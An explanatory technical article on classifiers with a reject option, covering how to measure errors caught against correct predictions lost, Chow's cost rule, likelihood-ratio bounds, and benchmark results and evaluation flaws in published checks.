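# Discarding a classifier's suspected errors: how many correct predictions are lost, and how to report it

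## What discarding a prediction does, and the two shares that describe it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one category from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or "malignant" or "benign" for a tissue scan. Machine-learned classifiers normally return an answer for every input, even when they have little basis for one. Where a wrong answer can injure someone, engineers may add a check that examines each prediction and discards the doubtful ones. C. K. Chow worked out the basic theory of such checks in papers published in 1957 and 1970. Machine-learning researchers now call the idea a reject option, selective classification or misclassification detection. Safety engineers use the term runtime monitor for a component that checks a classifier's outputs during operation and blocks those that look unsafe. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for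 Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) counted four research fields that all claimed to detect a classifier's failures, each with its own measures and baselines. Readers comparing published figures therefore first need to know what each figure measures.

Any practical check misses some wrong predictions and discards some correct ones. Two numbers describe how well it does. The share of errors caught is the fraction of all wrong predictions that the check discards. The share of correct predictions lost is the fraction of all correct predictions that it discards.

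### From prediction to fallback

Engineers can fit a check to a classifier that has already finished its training. The survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, calls this arrangement a dependent rejector, because the check works from the classifier's own output. For each input the classifier computes one number per category, usually probabilities that add up to one, and its prediction is the category with the largest. The check then attaches a confidence score to that prediction. The simplest score is the largest probability itself. If the score reaches a fixed threshold the system keeps the prediction, and if it falls short the system discards it. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, write the rule in one line, with h(x) for the prediction on input x, r(x) for its score and t for the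 threshold:

output = h(x) if r(x) ≥ t; otherwise a special symbol that means "rejected".

A classifier might give a photograph 0.48 for "ship", 0.45 for "aeroplane" and 0.07 for "truck". Its prediction is then "ship", with a score of 0.48, and a threshold of 0.80 discards that prediction. If a second photograph gets 0.97 for "ship", its prediction passes the threshold.

Hendrickx and colleagues point out that the score often only needs to rank predictions well, with the doubtful ones at the bottom, because the threshold just cuts the ranked list in two. The score does not have to be an accurate probability. Raising the threshold can only move predictions from kept to discarded, so each share either rises or stays the same. Changing the threshold therefore cannot catch more errors while losing fewer correct predictions; that requires a better score. Each threshold produces one pair of shares,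 called its operating point, and a check with an adjustable threshold has a series of these points.

When the check discards a prediction, the system may no longer act on it unaided. A fallback then determines what happens to the input. The fallback may be a person, a simpler system, a repeated measurement, or a safe stop. The discarded prediction need not be deleted. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules from their mass spectra, notes that a rejected identification can stay on file as a low-confidence candidate for an expert to look at.

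A check that discards suspected errors turns each discarded answer, right or wrong, into a missing one. It doesn't correct any answers, so if a fallback then gets the case right, the correction comes from the fallback. When a developer reports that accuracy rose after adding a check, the classifier has not improved on any input. The number of correct answers has stayed the same or fallen, and accuracy rose because the total number of answers counted fell by a larger proportion.

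### The table of four cells

A prediction is correct or wrong, and the check keeps or discards it, which gives four cells. Every measure of the check's performance at a given threshold comes from the counts in these cells. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) builds its measures on them. *DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) gives them the names that many later papers use. A *true rejection* is a wrong prediction discarded, a *false rejection* is a correct one discarded, a *false acceptance* is a wrong one kept, and a *true acceptance* is a correct one kept.

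Granese and colleagues tested their check on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. The classifier was right 95% of the time. With the threshold set to catch 95% of its errors, the check also discarded 17.9% of its correct predictions. For 10,000 predictions, those rates give the following counts, rounded where necessary.

| | Kept | Discarded | Total |
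|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7,800 | 1,700 | 9,500 |
| Wrong | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Total | 7,825 | 2,175 | 10,000 |

The commonly used quantities are all ratios of these counts. The names in brackets are the ones used in the literature.

| Quantity | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught (true rejection rate) | wrong and discarded ÷ all wrong | 475 ÷ 500 = 95% |
| Share of correct predictions lost (false rejection rate) | correct and discarded ÷ all correct | 1,700 ÷ 9,500 = 17.9% |
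| Base error rate | all wrong ÷ all inputs | 500 ÷ 10,000 = 5% |
| Coverage | all kept ÷ all inputs | 7,825 ÷ 10,000 = 78% |
| Error rate among kept predictions (selective risk) | wrong and kept ÷ all kept | 25 ÷ 7,825 = 0.32% |
| Undetected-error rate (generalised risk) | wrong and kept ÷ all inputs | 25 ÷ 10,000 = 0.25% |
| Precision of discarding | wrong and discarded ÷ all discarded | 475 ÷ 2,175 = 22% |

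A user who sees only the kept predictions gets one error in about 313 answers, down from one in 20 before the check. The people or machines behind the fallback get 2,175 cases, and the classifier was right in 1,700 of them. The check discarded between three and four correct answers for every error it caught.

The two rates that describe surviving errors are easy to confuse here because their values are close. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, distinguish them by the question each one answers. The error rate among kept predictions (0.32%) tells a patient whose scan has passed the check how likely that result is to be wrong. A hospital that wants to know how often an arriving scan will end in an unnoticed error needs the undetected-error rate (0.25%), which also counts the scans that the check will discard.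 The ratio of the first rate to the second grows as coverage falls, reaching ten at a coverage of 10%.

Given the base error rate, the two shares are enough to recover every other entry. Write e for the base error rate, c for the share of errors caught and l for the share of correct predictions lost. Then:

- coverage = 1 − e·c − (1 − e)·l
- undetected-error rate = e·(1 − c)
- error rate among kept predictions = e·(1 − c) ÷ coverage
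- precision of discarding = e·c ÷ (e·c + (1 − e)·l)

Each of the two shares is calculated from one row of the first table, either the wrong predictions or the correct ones, so neither depends on how many errors the classifier made. The other measures combine both rows, so the same check can produce quite different values for them when the classifier is more or less accurate.

Condessa and colleagues also propose a measure that adds the correct predictions kept to the wrong predictions discarded and divides the total by the number of inputs. In the example, that is 8,275 out of 10,000, or 83%. Without any check, the figure is the classifier's accuracy, 95%. By this measure, which treats a lost correct prediction as equal to a surviving error, the check makes the system's decisions worse even though it removes 19 in 20 errors. Few people who work on safety would treat the two as equal, so whether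 the check is worth using depends on how much harm each one does.

### How each figure misleads when it stands alone

A check that discards every prediction catches every error, and one that discards none loses no correct predictions. A report that gives only one of the two shares therefore cannot rule out a useless check. For example, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-image collection, tested whether language models would refuse to classify documents that belonged to none of the sixteen available categories. The paper concedes that a model that rejected every document would have scored 100%, and that it did not measure how often the models rejected documents they should have accepted.

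*Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) shows how far apart the two shares can be. It compares models that must pick an option from a list or reject the request. They should reject exactly when the right option is missing, which is a little different from catching a classifier's mistakes, but the arithmetic is the same. On one set of texts, a model called Laya rejected 97.2% of the requests it should have rejected, but also 69.7% of those it should have answered. Another model, Jev, rejected only 24.8% of the requests it should have rejected, and none of the 109 it should have answered. Laya is far better on detection alone, while a report of only false rejections would make Jev look perfect and hide that it let through three quarters of the requests it should have rejected.

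The error rate among kept predictions can lead to the same mistake, though less obviously, because it looks like a complete account of safety. Condessa and colleagues compare a check that discards exactly the wrong predictions with one that also discards some correct ones. Both leave no errors among the kept predictions. Reporting the fraction discarded helps, but readers also need the classifier's original error rate to work out how many correct predictions were lost. Tran and Aygun (2026) report in *WisdomNet* that a neural network with an extra output for doubtful cases cut the error rate to 0% while rejecting no more than about 10% of the data. Suppose it rejected exactly 10%. If the original classifier was wrong on 10% of inputs, every rejected prediction was an error and the check was perfect. If it was wrong on 2%, four out of five rejected predictions were correct, and the check lost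 8.2% of all correct predictions.

Coverage alone is also a poor measure of a check. Discarding 22% of predictions at random would match the example's coverage of 78% but leave the error rate among kept predictions unchanged at 5%. Random discarding is the baseline for the two shares because it catches errors and loses correct predictions at the same rate. A check is therefore useful only to the extent that the share of errors it catches exceeds the share of correct predictions it loses. Precision of discarding is also inadequate alone. A check that discarded only one of 10,000 predictions, and happened to hit an error, would have 100% precision but leave 499 errors in place.

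Many researchers fix one share and report the other. Granese and colleagues report the share of correct predictions lost at the threshold that catches 95% of errors, and *X-MAP* (2026) uses the same measure for spam and phishing filters. This number describes the check only at that threshold, and readers also need the base error rate to work out how many cases will go to the fallback.

### Wrong predictions and unfamiliar inputs

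Much of the research on checks is about detecting inputs that differ from the classifier's training data, which researchers call *out-of-distribution*. This is not the same as detecting wrong predictions, which are the dangerous ones. The two are related, since classifiers tend to do worse on unfamiliar inputs, but a classifier can be right on an unfamiliar input and wrong on a familiar one.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) showed that a classifier can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones. They brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs in steps, and an image network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. At the first step, the pictures already differ from anything in the training data, but the network still labels four in five of them correctly. A check that discarded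 all of them as unfamiliar would lose about four correct predictions for each error it caught. Even on the 50,000 photographs it had trained on, the most familiar inputs possible, the same network misclassified 127.

They then simulated using a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs to catch errors, which was easy because they knew which images they had added. In the most favourable setting, the added images belonged to categories the classifier had never learned, so every prediction on them was wrong and discarding them lost no correct predictions. Even so, in most of the 18 experiments of this type, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. The percentage depends on the proportion of new images in the mix. With altered images and images doctored to fool the classifier, the detector missed a larger share of the errors and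 also discarded many correct predictions.

A low confidence score is also an unreliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs that is shown a picture of an aeroplane. If the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier may label it with high confidence, and a check based on confidence will miss the error. Familiar inputs, meanwhile, often get low scores because they are ambiguous. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, where categories overlap or the model cannot represent the boundary between them, from novelty rejection, where the input is unlike the training data. Most classifiers' probabilities reflect only ambiguity, so detecting novelty requires a separate model of the training data or a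 different kind of score.

A check may still use unfamiliarity, or any other score that helps, to decide which predictions to discard. The dispute is over how to evaluate the check, and Guérin and colleagues have the stronger argument. "Unfamiliar" has no agreed boundary (for example, no agreed brightness at which a photograph becomes unfamiliar), whereas anyone with labelled test data can count how many wrong predictions and how many correct ones a check discarded. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds for runtime monitors, adopts that standard, under which a good monitor rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, wherever the input came from.

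## What theory settles: base rates, costs and the best possible check

The two shares and the base error rate also determine when discarding lowers the error rate. Together with the costs assigned to an error and a discard, they determine when discarding is worthwhile.

### When discarding lowers the error rate

As before, e is the base error rate, c the share of errors caught and l the share of correct predictions lost. The fraction discarded, d, is one minus the coverage:

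d = e·c + (1 − e)·l

The error rate among kept predictions, k, is then:

k = e·(1 − c) ÷ (1 − d)

Discarding lowers the error rate among kept predictions exactly when the share of errors caught (c) exceeds the share of correct predictions lost (l). The error rate among kept predictions is k = e(1 − c) ÷ (1 − d), where e is the original error rate and d is the share of all predictions discarded. So k is smaller than e exactly when d is smaller than c. Since d is a weighted average of c and l, with weights e and 1 − e, this happens exactly when l is smaller than c. If c and l are equal, the error rate stays the same, and if l is larger, it rises. The proof assumes that the classifier is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and that the check keeps at least some predictions.

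This condition does not depend on the base error rate. A check that makes a poor classifier's kept predictions more accurate would do the same for an excellent classifier, provided the two shares stayed the same. However, the number of correct predictions discarded for each error removed depends heavily on the base error rate.

### Why a more accurate classifier makes each caught error dearer

For every error it catches, a check loses (1 − e)·l ÷ (e·c) correct predictions. In the running example, with 95% accuracy, 95% of errors caught and 17.9% of correct predictions lost, that comes to about 3.6. Suppose that engineers replace the classifier with one that is right 99% of the time, and that the two shares do not change. Per 10,000 predictions:

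| | 95% accuracy | 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions discarded | 475 | 95 |
| Correct predictions discarded | 1,700 | 1,772 |
| Correct predictions lost per error caught | 3.6 | 18.7 |
| Precision of discarding | 22% | 5.1% |
| Error rate among kept predictions | 0.32% | 0.06% |

The fallback's workload shrinks only slightly, from 2,175 cases to 1,867, because most of the discarded predictions were correct. But a reviewer who used to find an error in about one case in five now finds one in about twenty. To bring the precision back to 22%, the check would have to discard only 3.4% of correct predictions while still catching 95% of errors.

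Frequent errors can also make the precision of discarding high even when a check discards a large share of correct predictions. Granese and colleagues tested their check on TinyImageNet, a harder collection of photographs on which the classifier was right only 63% of the time. At the threshold that caught 95% of errors, the check discarded 45.8% of correct predictions, compared with 17.9% on CIFAR-10. But because errors were common, it discarded only about 0.8 correct predictions per error caught. Precision of discarding is therefore unsuitable for ranking checks that work with different classifiers.

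Holding the two shares fixed isolates the effect of the base rate, but in practice improving a classifier's accuracy may change them. Retraining changes which predictions are wrong, and the remaining errors may be easier or harder to detect than the old ones, so engineers have to measure the shares again for each new classifier.

### Chow's rule for a single input

Whether it is worthwhile to lose 3.6 correct predictions per caught error depends on how much each matters. The standard treatment comes from work on machines that read cheques. *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957) considers a reader for numerals printed in magnetic ink, where worn print or electrical noise could garble the signal. Chow assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected total weight. *On optimum recognition error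 and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives a general relation between the rates of error and rejection. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

The rule takes only a few lines to derive. Let a wrong answer that the system acts on cost C(error), let a discard cost C(discard), and let a correct answer cost nothing. Suppose that the prediction on some input has a probability p of being wrong. Keeping it costs p·C(error) on average. Discarding it costs C(discard) whether it was right or wrong. Discarding is cheaper when

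p > C(discard) ÷ C(error)

λ denotes the ratio on the right. If a missed tumour costs fifty times as much as a second reading of the scan, λ is 2%, and the rule discards every prediction with more than a 2% chance of being wrong.

The same reasoning relates the undetected-error rate to the fraction of inputs discarded. Suppose the check discards every input whose probability of error exceeds a threshold t. Lowering t slightly discards a few more inputs, each with a probability of error close to t, so the undetected-error rate falls by t times the increase in the fraction discarded. Chow (1970) pointed out that adding up these steps gives the error rate from the discard rates alone, without labelled data. The accuracy of the result depends on how accurate the probabilities of error are.

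### The break-even point for a whole policy

A hospital deciding whether to install a check has to judge all of its discards together. Without the check, each input costs e·C(error) on average. With it, each input costs e·(1 − c)·C(error) for the surviving errors plus d·C(discard) for the discards. The second sum is smaller when

e·c ÷ d > λ

The left-hand side is the precision of discarding, so a check beats no check when its precision exceeds the cost ratio. In the running example the precision is 22%, so the check is worth using if an error costs more than about 4.6 times as much as a discard. With the 99% classifier, an error would have to cost nearly 20 times as much.

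Another alternative to the check is to send every input to the fallback, which costs C(discard) per input. The check costs less than this when k is smaller than λ, so it is the best of the three options when λ lies between the error rate among kept predictions and the precision of discarding. In the running example, those limits are 0.32% and 22%, so an error must cost between about 4.6 and 313 times as much as a discard. If an error costs more than about 313 times as much, even the kept predictions are too risky to use without the fallback.

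Chow's rule is a marginal condition, met when one more discard would do more good than harm. The break-even condition is an average over all of a policy's discards, so a policy can meet it even if its last discards do more harm than good. Measurements in *GCUL* (Fan, Zhang and Chen, 2026) show the difference. In one test, a classifier sorted short texts into eleven emotions and was wrong on 11.3% of them. Its confidence score was the largest probability. The precision of all discards at each threshold, and of only those that the stricter threshold added, can be calculated from the reported accuracies.

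| Fraction discarded | Accuracy among kept predictions | Precision of all discards | Precision of the added discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.15% | 91.66% | 79% | 79% |
| 12.40% | 96.94% | 69% | 64% |
| 14.56% | 98.12% | 67% | 50% |
| 16.74% | 99.04% | 63% | 37% |

Suppose that a discard does 45% as much harm as an error. The policy in the bottom row is then comfortably better than no check, because 63% of its discards were errors. But only 37% of the discards added in the last step were errors, so that step did more harm than good. Stopping at 14.56% would have been better, even though it leaves a lower accuracy among the kept predictions. A policy with a target such as "catch 95% of errors" ignores the relative harm of discards and errors, so it may stop well before or well after the point where further discards do more harm than good.

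If the error probabilities are accurate, any policy that follows Chow's rule also meets the break-even condition. Every prediction it discards has an error probability above λ, so the average over the discarded predictions is also above λ.

### A formula that mixes two denominators

Fan and colleagues also propose a check of their own, called GCUL, and a formula for predicting whether it will be worth using. GCUL groups the training texts by how the model represents them internally, relabels the most mixed group as "uncertain", and trains a new classifier with "uncertain" as an extra category. In the notation used above, their formula for the gain, measured in units of the cost of one error, is:

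gain = e − k − λ·d

The first term counts errors per input, and the last counts discards per input. The middle term, however, counts errors per *kept prediction*. These do not add up to the cost of anything, because the kept predictions are fewer than the inputs. (The paper's formula for the cost without a check also contains the total number of inputs, which the formula for the cost with GCUL lacks and which then vanishes from the result.) Counting everything per input means multiplying k by 1 − d, the fraction kept:

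gain = e − (1 − d)·k − λ·d = e·c − λ·d

The published formula understates the gain by k·d. Its break-even point is also too low. It requires λ to be below the paper's "selectivity score", which equals the precision of discarding minus the error rate among kept predictions, but the correct limit is the precision alone. Someone using the formula would therefore never accept a check that raises costs, but could reject one that lowers them.

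In the running example, the correction moves the limit only from 21.5% to 21.8%, because few errors survive. It makes a great difference when the classifier is poor. On GoEmotions, a collection of online comments with fine-grained emotion labels, the base classifier was wrong 62.01% of the time. In one configuration GCUL discarded 3.24% of inputs and raised the accuracy among kept predictions from 37.99% to 38.15%. The published formula puts the break-even cost ratio at about 5% for these figures. Per 10,000 inputs, though, 324 discards brought the number of errors down from 6,201 to 5,985. That is 216 fewer errors, or 67 for every 100 discards, so the break-even ratio is 67%. (Because GCUL retrains the classifier, some of the reduction may come from changed answers.)

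The paper concludes that none of the methods it tested gives a meaningful gain on GoEmotions, and it counts its own formula's prediction of no gain there as a success. At the paper's target cost ratio of 15%, GCUL does reduce the total cost, because its 324 discards cost as much as 49 errors and avoid 216. But discarding 324 inputs at random would have avoided about 201 errors, so this reduction is no argument for GCUL. Sending everything to the fallback costs least at that ratio, the equivalent of 1,500 errors instead of about 6,030, and a correct formula would have shown this.

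The effect of the mixed denominators is clearest when predictions are discarded at random. Then c equals l, k equals e, and the published formula gives a loss for every positive λ. Per input, however, the gain is d·(e − λ), which is positive whenever the classifier's error rate exceeds the cost ratio. A check can therefore lower the total cost without lowering the error rate among kept predictions, or the reverse.

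### The best possible check

If we knew how often each kind of input leads to an error, we could use a result that Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 to choose which predictions a check should discard. Suppose all possible inputs are divided into small groups. Discarding a group catches some share of the errors and loses some share of the correct predictions. To catch as many errors as possible for a fixed loss, the check should discard groups in order of the ratio of the first share to the second, from highest to lowest, until it reaches the permitted loss. Replacing a discarded group with one with a lower ratio would catch fewer errors for the same loss.

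With very small groups, the ratio becomes a likelihood ratio, which is how common an input is among wrong predictions divided by how common it is among correct ones. The best possible check discards an input when this ratio exceeds a threshold. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, present this as the first framework of its kind for selective classification, although Granese and colleagues had defined the same discard region in 2021. Neyman-Pearson methods also apply to choosing directly between two categories. For that problem, *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) derives a best rule that depends on the likelihood ratio between the categories.

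Chow's rule and the likelihood-ratio test look different, but they put the inputs in the same order. By Bayes' theorem,

p ÷ (1 − p) = [e ÷ (1 − e)] × likelihood ratio

so a higher ratio always means a higher probability of error. The costs only determine how far down the list to go. They do so together with the base error rate. With a cost ratio of 10%, Chow's rule discards an input when it is about 2.1 times as common among errors as among correct predictions if the classifier is 95% accurate, and 11 times as common if it is 99% accurate. A better classifier deserves stronger evidence before anyone overrides it.

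Granese and colleagues also prove a limit on what any check can achieve. A check fails in two ways, by missing a share 1 − c of the errors and by losing a share l of the correct predictions. The sum of these two failure rates obeys

(1 − c) + l ≥ 1 − TV

TV is the total variation distance between the distribution of inputs that the classifier gets wrong and the distribution of those it gets right. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, and it runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. Each discarded input adds its frequency among errors to c and its frequency among correct predictions to l, so c − l reaches its maximum, TV, when the check discards exactly those inputs that are more common among errors than among correct predictions.

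A check that minimises the sum of the two failure rates discards every input with a likelihood ratio above 1, which means every input whose probability of error is above the base error rate. In the running example, it would discard every prediction with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. That is the right policy only if a discard is 5% as bad as an error, so the minimum sum measures how well errors can be separated from correct predictions but is a poor guide to setting a threshold.

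### What the bound means where categories overlap

Some inputs do not determine their category. Two scans may look identical even though only one patient has cancer, and no classifier can then be right about both. A check cannot tell them apart either, so it must treat them alike or choose at random. How much this matters depends on how the ambiguity is spread across inputs. Suppose three classifiers are each 95% accurate and, within each group of inputs, nothing distinguishes the wrong predictions from the correct ones.

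| Where the errors occur | TV | Correct predictions lost if the best check catches every error | Precision of discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of inputs, each with a 50% chance of error | 0.95 | 5.3% | 50% |
| 25% of inputs, each with a 20% chance of error | 0.79 | 21% | 20% |
| All inputs, each with a 5% chance of error | 0 | 100% | 5% |

The accuracy is the same in each row, and no improvement to the score could reduce the losses. In the last row, every check is equivalent to discarding at random. Improving the limit requires new information, such as a second sensor or another laboratory test that separates inputs that used to look the same. A check that reads only the classifier's output probabilities may be unable to distinguish inputs that differ in the original image, so its limit can be worse than the limit for the full input, but never better.

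If every input determines its category, the wrong and the correct predictions never share an input. TV is then 1 and the bound falls to zero, which is true but unhelpful, because a perfect check would need the right answer for every input. Measured results can only set a minimum for TV. The check in the running example reaches c − l = 0.77, so TV there must be at least 0.77, apart from sampling error. It could be as high as 1, so the test results cannot show how much room for improvement remains.

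### How real scores approximate the ideal

Nobody knows the true likelihood ratio for a practical classifier. Granese and colleagues note that it is hard to learn partly because a good classifier makes few errors to learn from. The usual substitute is the largest output probability. Heng and Soh prove that this score is optimal if it is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 80% of predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct. Neural networks are often not calibrated. However, a score that is too high throughout can still be optimal if a higher score always goes with a higher chance of being right, because only the ranking of the inputs matters.

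Other scores are optimal under other assumptions. The difference between the classifier's two highest raw outputs is optimal if the classifier is calibrated and the remaining categories have negligible probability. Heng and Soh propose comparing an input's distance from training examples that the classifier got right with its distance from those it got wrong. One version is optimal if the model's internal features follow bell-shaped distributions, and another approaches the optimum as the number of examples grows without limit. They report that their methods did better than existing ones in their experiments, but the proofs don't guarantee this for a new classifier, whose data may not meet the assumptions.

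Granese and colleagues square all the output probabilities, add up the squares and subtract the total from 1. For the photograph with 0.48 for "ship", 0.45 for "aeroplane" and 0.07 for "truck", this gives 0.56. If the last two were 0.26 each, the result would be 0.63, even though the largest probability would still be 0.48. Using all the probabilities made little difference on CIFAR-10. At 95% of errors caught, the check lost 17.9% of correct predictions, against 18.2% for the largest probability alone.

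Chow's rule compares the probability of error with a cost ratio, so the probabilities must be accurate as well as correctly ranked. If the classifier reports a 1% chance of error when the true chance is 5%, a threshold of 2% will keep predictions that should be discarded. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. Engineers can also choose the threshold by measuring costs on labelled data, though a limited sample makes that choice uncertain.

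### Where the cost model runs out

Few people who use a classifier can say what λ is. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026) judges a system that predicts properties of candidate drug molecules. It assigns a benefit of 1 to a correct confident prediction, a cost of 5 to a wrong one and a cost of 0.5 to a molecule sent to the laboratory, and stresses that the structure matters more than the exact numbers. These values give a cost ratio of (0.5 + 1) ÷ (5 + 1), or 25%, because discarding a correct prediction also forfeits its benefit of 1. Leaving out that benefit would give 0.5 ÷ 5, or 10%. A check with a precision of 22% would pass at 10% but fails at 25%. If a wrong prediction cost 10 instead of 5, the full ratio would fall to 14% and the check would pass. When costs are this uncertain, it is safer to report the range of ratios for which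 a check is worthwhile than a single verdict.

Some errors also do more harm than others. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, gave a mistake a higher cost the more clear-cut the case was. For online comments, they based the cost on several people's votes on whether the comment was toxic, so a mistake on a unanimous case counted much more than one on an evenly split case. A model that was wrong on 5.3% of comments incurred only 1.8% of the total possible cost, because its mistakes were mostly on disputed comments. The gap was much smaller for photographs of wild and cultivated plants, where 11.1% of predictions were wrong and incurred 9.3% of the total possible cost.

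A check that discards ambiguous cases first may therefore catch many errors but prevent little harm. This need not hold in safety-critical work, where misclassifying an ambiguous case, such as a half-hidden pedestrian, can do great harm. Chow's rule still applies if each input has its own costs. The check should then discard an input when the probability of error times the cost of that error exceeds the cost of discarding the input. The best order for discarding inputs therefore depends on the cost of each error as well as its probability.

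The cost of a discard is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how well the fallback performs. If the fallback gets a fraction f of the discarded cases wrong, and its errors cost as much as the classifier's, then λ equals f plus the cost of handling a case, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error. In the running example, the classifier was wrong on 22% of the discarded cases, so even a fallback that cost nothing to run would need an error rate below 22% on those cases to be worth using. The fallback's error rate on ordinary cases is the wrong value for f, since the discarded cases may be hard for people too.

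The cost of a discard may also rise with the number of discards, because each new case in a growing queue delays the others and reviewers under pressure may make more mistakes. The cost to compare with p·C(error) is the extra cost of one more case, including the delay to the rest. While the queue is filling up, this is higher than the average cost per case, so a team that divides its review budget by the number of cases will underestimate the cost of a discard, set the limit on the probability of error too low and discard too much. If the fallback has a fixed capacity, that capacity may determine the threshold instead of the cost ratio. Chow allowed for this in 1957 with an alternative goal, to minimise the error rate for a given rejection rate. With room for 1,000 cases in every 10,000, the best policy is to discard the 1,000 predictions most likely to be wrong, stopping sooner only if the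 next discard would cost more than it saves.

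## Benchmark tests: how many correct predictions it costs to catch most errors

Nobody can calculate the best possible check for a real classifier, so researchers test actual checks on public data sets with the right answer for every input.

### How the usual test works

Researchers run a trained classifier on a labelled test set of inputs that were not used in training. They mark each prediction as correct or wrong, compute a confidence score for it, and sort the predictions by score. Then they raise the threshold until 95% of the wrong predictions fall below it. The result is the share of correct predictions that also fall below it. To compare several ways of computing the score, they repeat the procedure with each one. The predictions stay the same, so any difference in the results should come from the ranking.

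The result depends heavily on the classifier's high-confidence errors. In the running example, the threshold has to rise until only 25 of the 500 errors remain. If some of the last errors to be caught score as high as typical correct predictions, the threshold has to rise above most of the correct predictions to catch them. A check may therefore catch the first 80% of errors while discarding few correct predictions, then discard most of the correct predictions to catch the next 15%.

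### Losses on seven data sets

Granese and colleagues ran this test in 2021 on four collections of images and three of customer reviews. Their check, DOCTOR, uses the squared class probabilities. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories, and IMDb contains film reviews that the classifier labels positive or negative. The last column of the table can be calculated from the accuracy and the share lost.

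| Test data | Accuracy | Correct predictions lost, DOCTOR | Correct predictions lost, largest probability | Correct predictions lost per error caught, DOCTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 17.9% | 18.2% | 3.6 |
| SVHN | 96% | 38.6% | 38.6% | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78% | 40.6% | 40.5% | 1.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 63% | 45.8% | 45.8% | 0.8 |
| Amazon, fashion | 85% | 27.1% | 50.1% | 1.6 |
| Amazon, software | 73% | 73.2% | 86.6% | 2.1 |
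| IMDb | 90% | 54.2% | 61.7% | 5.1 |

Accuracy is a poor guide to the share of correct predictions lost. The SVHN classifier is slightly more accurate than the CIFAR-10 classifier, but its check discards more than twice the share of correct predictions because its errors are harder to tell from its correct answers. The fallback would receive 22% of all inputs on CIFAR-10, 41% on SVHN, and 58% on IMDb, even though the IMDb classifier is right nine times out of ten.

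All of these networks are designs from the 2010s, so newer classifiers may do better or worse. CIFAR-10, the easiest case in the set, lost about 18% of correct predictions, and the other six cases all lost more.

On images, the choice between DOCTOR's score and the largest probability made little difference. A third score, based on how far the classifier's output lies from the average output for each category, did much worse, losing 30.8% of correct predictions on CIFAR-10 and 85.8% on SVHN. Granese and colleagues also tried altering each image slightly before scoring it, which reduced the share of correct predictions DOCTOR lost on CIFAR-10 to 13.9%. But they had no separate data for tuning the alteration and reported settings that gave favourable results on average across the test sets, so the gain could be smaller on new data.

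### Identical rankings with different results

The reviews show a much larger gap between the two scores, 23 percentage points in the case of fashion. Granese and colleagues attribute DOCTOR's better results to its use of all the probabilities, where the simpler score uses only the largest. That cannot be the reason on IMDb, which has only two categories. If the larger probability is p, the other must be 1 − p, and one minus the sum of the squares is

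1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

This comes to 0.48 when p is 0.6 and 0.18 when p is 0.9, and it keeps falling as p approaches 1. Both scores therefore rank the reviews in the same order. The cutoff that catches 95% of the errors should discard the same correct predictions under either score, yet the published losses are 54.2% and 61.7%. When *X-MAP* compared DOCTOR's score with two others computed from the same probabilities, on messages with two categories, all three performed identically.

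A second version of DOCTOR has the same problem. It discards a prediction when (1 − p) ÷ p exceeds a threshold, where p is again the largest probability. This ratio falls as p rises, regardless of the number of categories, so this version always ranks predictions in the same order as the largest probability does. Yet on fashion reviews it lost 26.3% of correct predictions while the largest probability lost 50.1%, so something other than the ranking must have produced the difference.

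The likely cause is the way the researchers searched for the threshold. They did not try every score that occurred in the test data. They tried evenly spaced values between the lowest score and the highest. An appendix repeats the CIFAR-10 test with different numbers of values, again at 95% of errors caught:

| Thresholds tried | DOCTOR | DOCTOR, second version | Largest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
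| 10 | 91.6% | 69.7% | 89.3% |
| 100 | 80.6% | 63.4% | 73.5% |
| 1,000 | 53.1% | 48.3% | 28.9% |
| 10,000 | 18.4% | 18.6% | 18.0% |

Changing only the number of thresholds changes DOCTOR's loss of correct predictions from 91.6% to 18.4%. With 1,000 thresholds, two scores that rank the photographs identically appear to differ by 19 points. In the last row, the largest probability does slightly better than DOCTOR, whereas DOCTOR leads by 0.3 points in the main results. That lead is too small to show that DOCTOR is better.

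A plausible explanation is that neural networks often give most of their correct predictions a probability very close to 1, where an evenly spaced grid has few thresholds. If the best threshold falls between two on the grid, the evaluation has to use the stricter one, which discards many more correct predictions.

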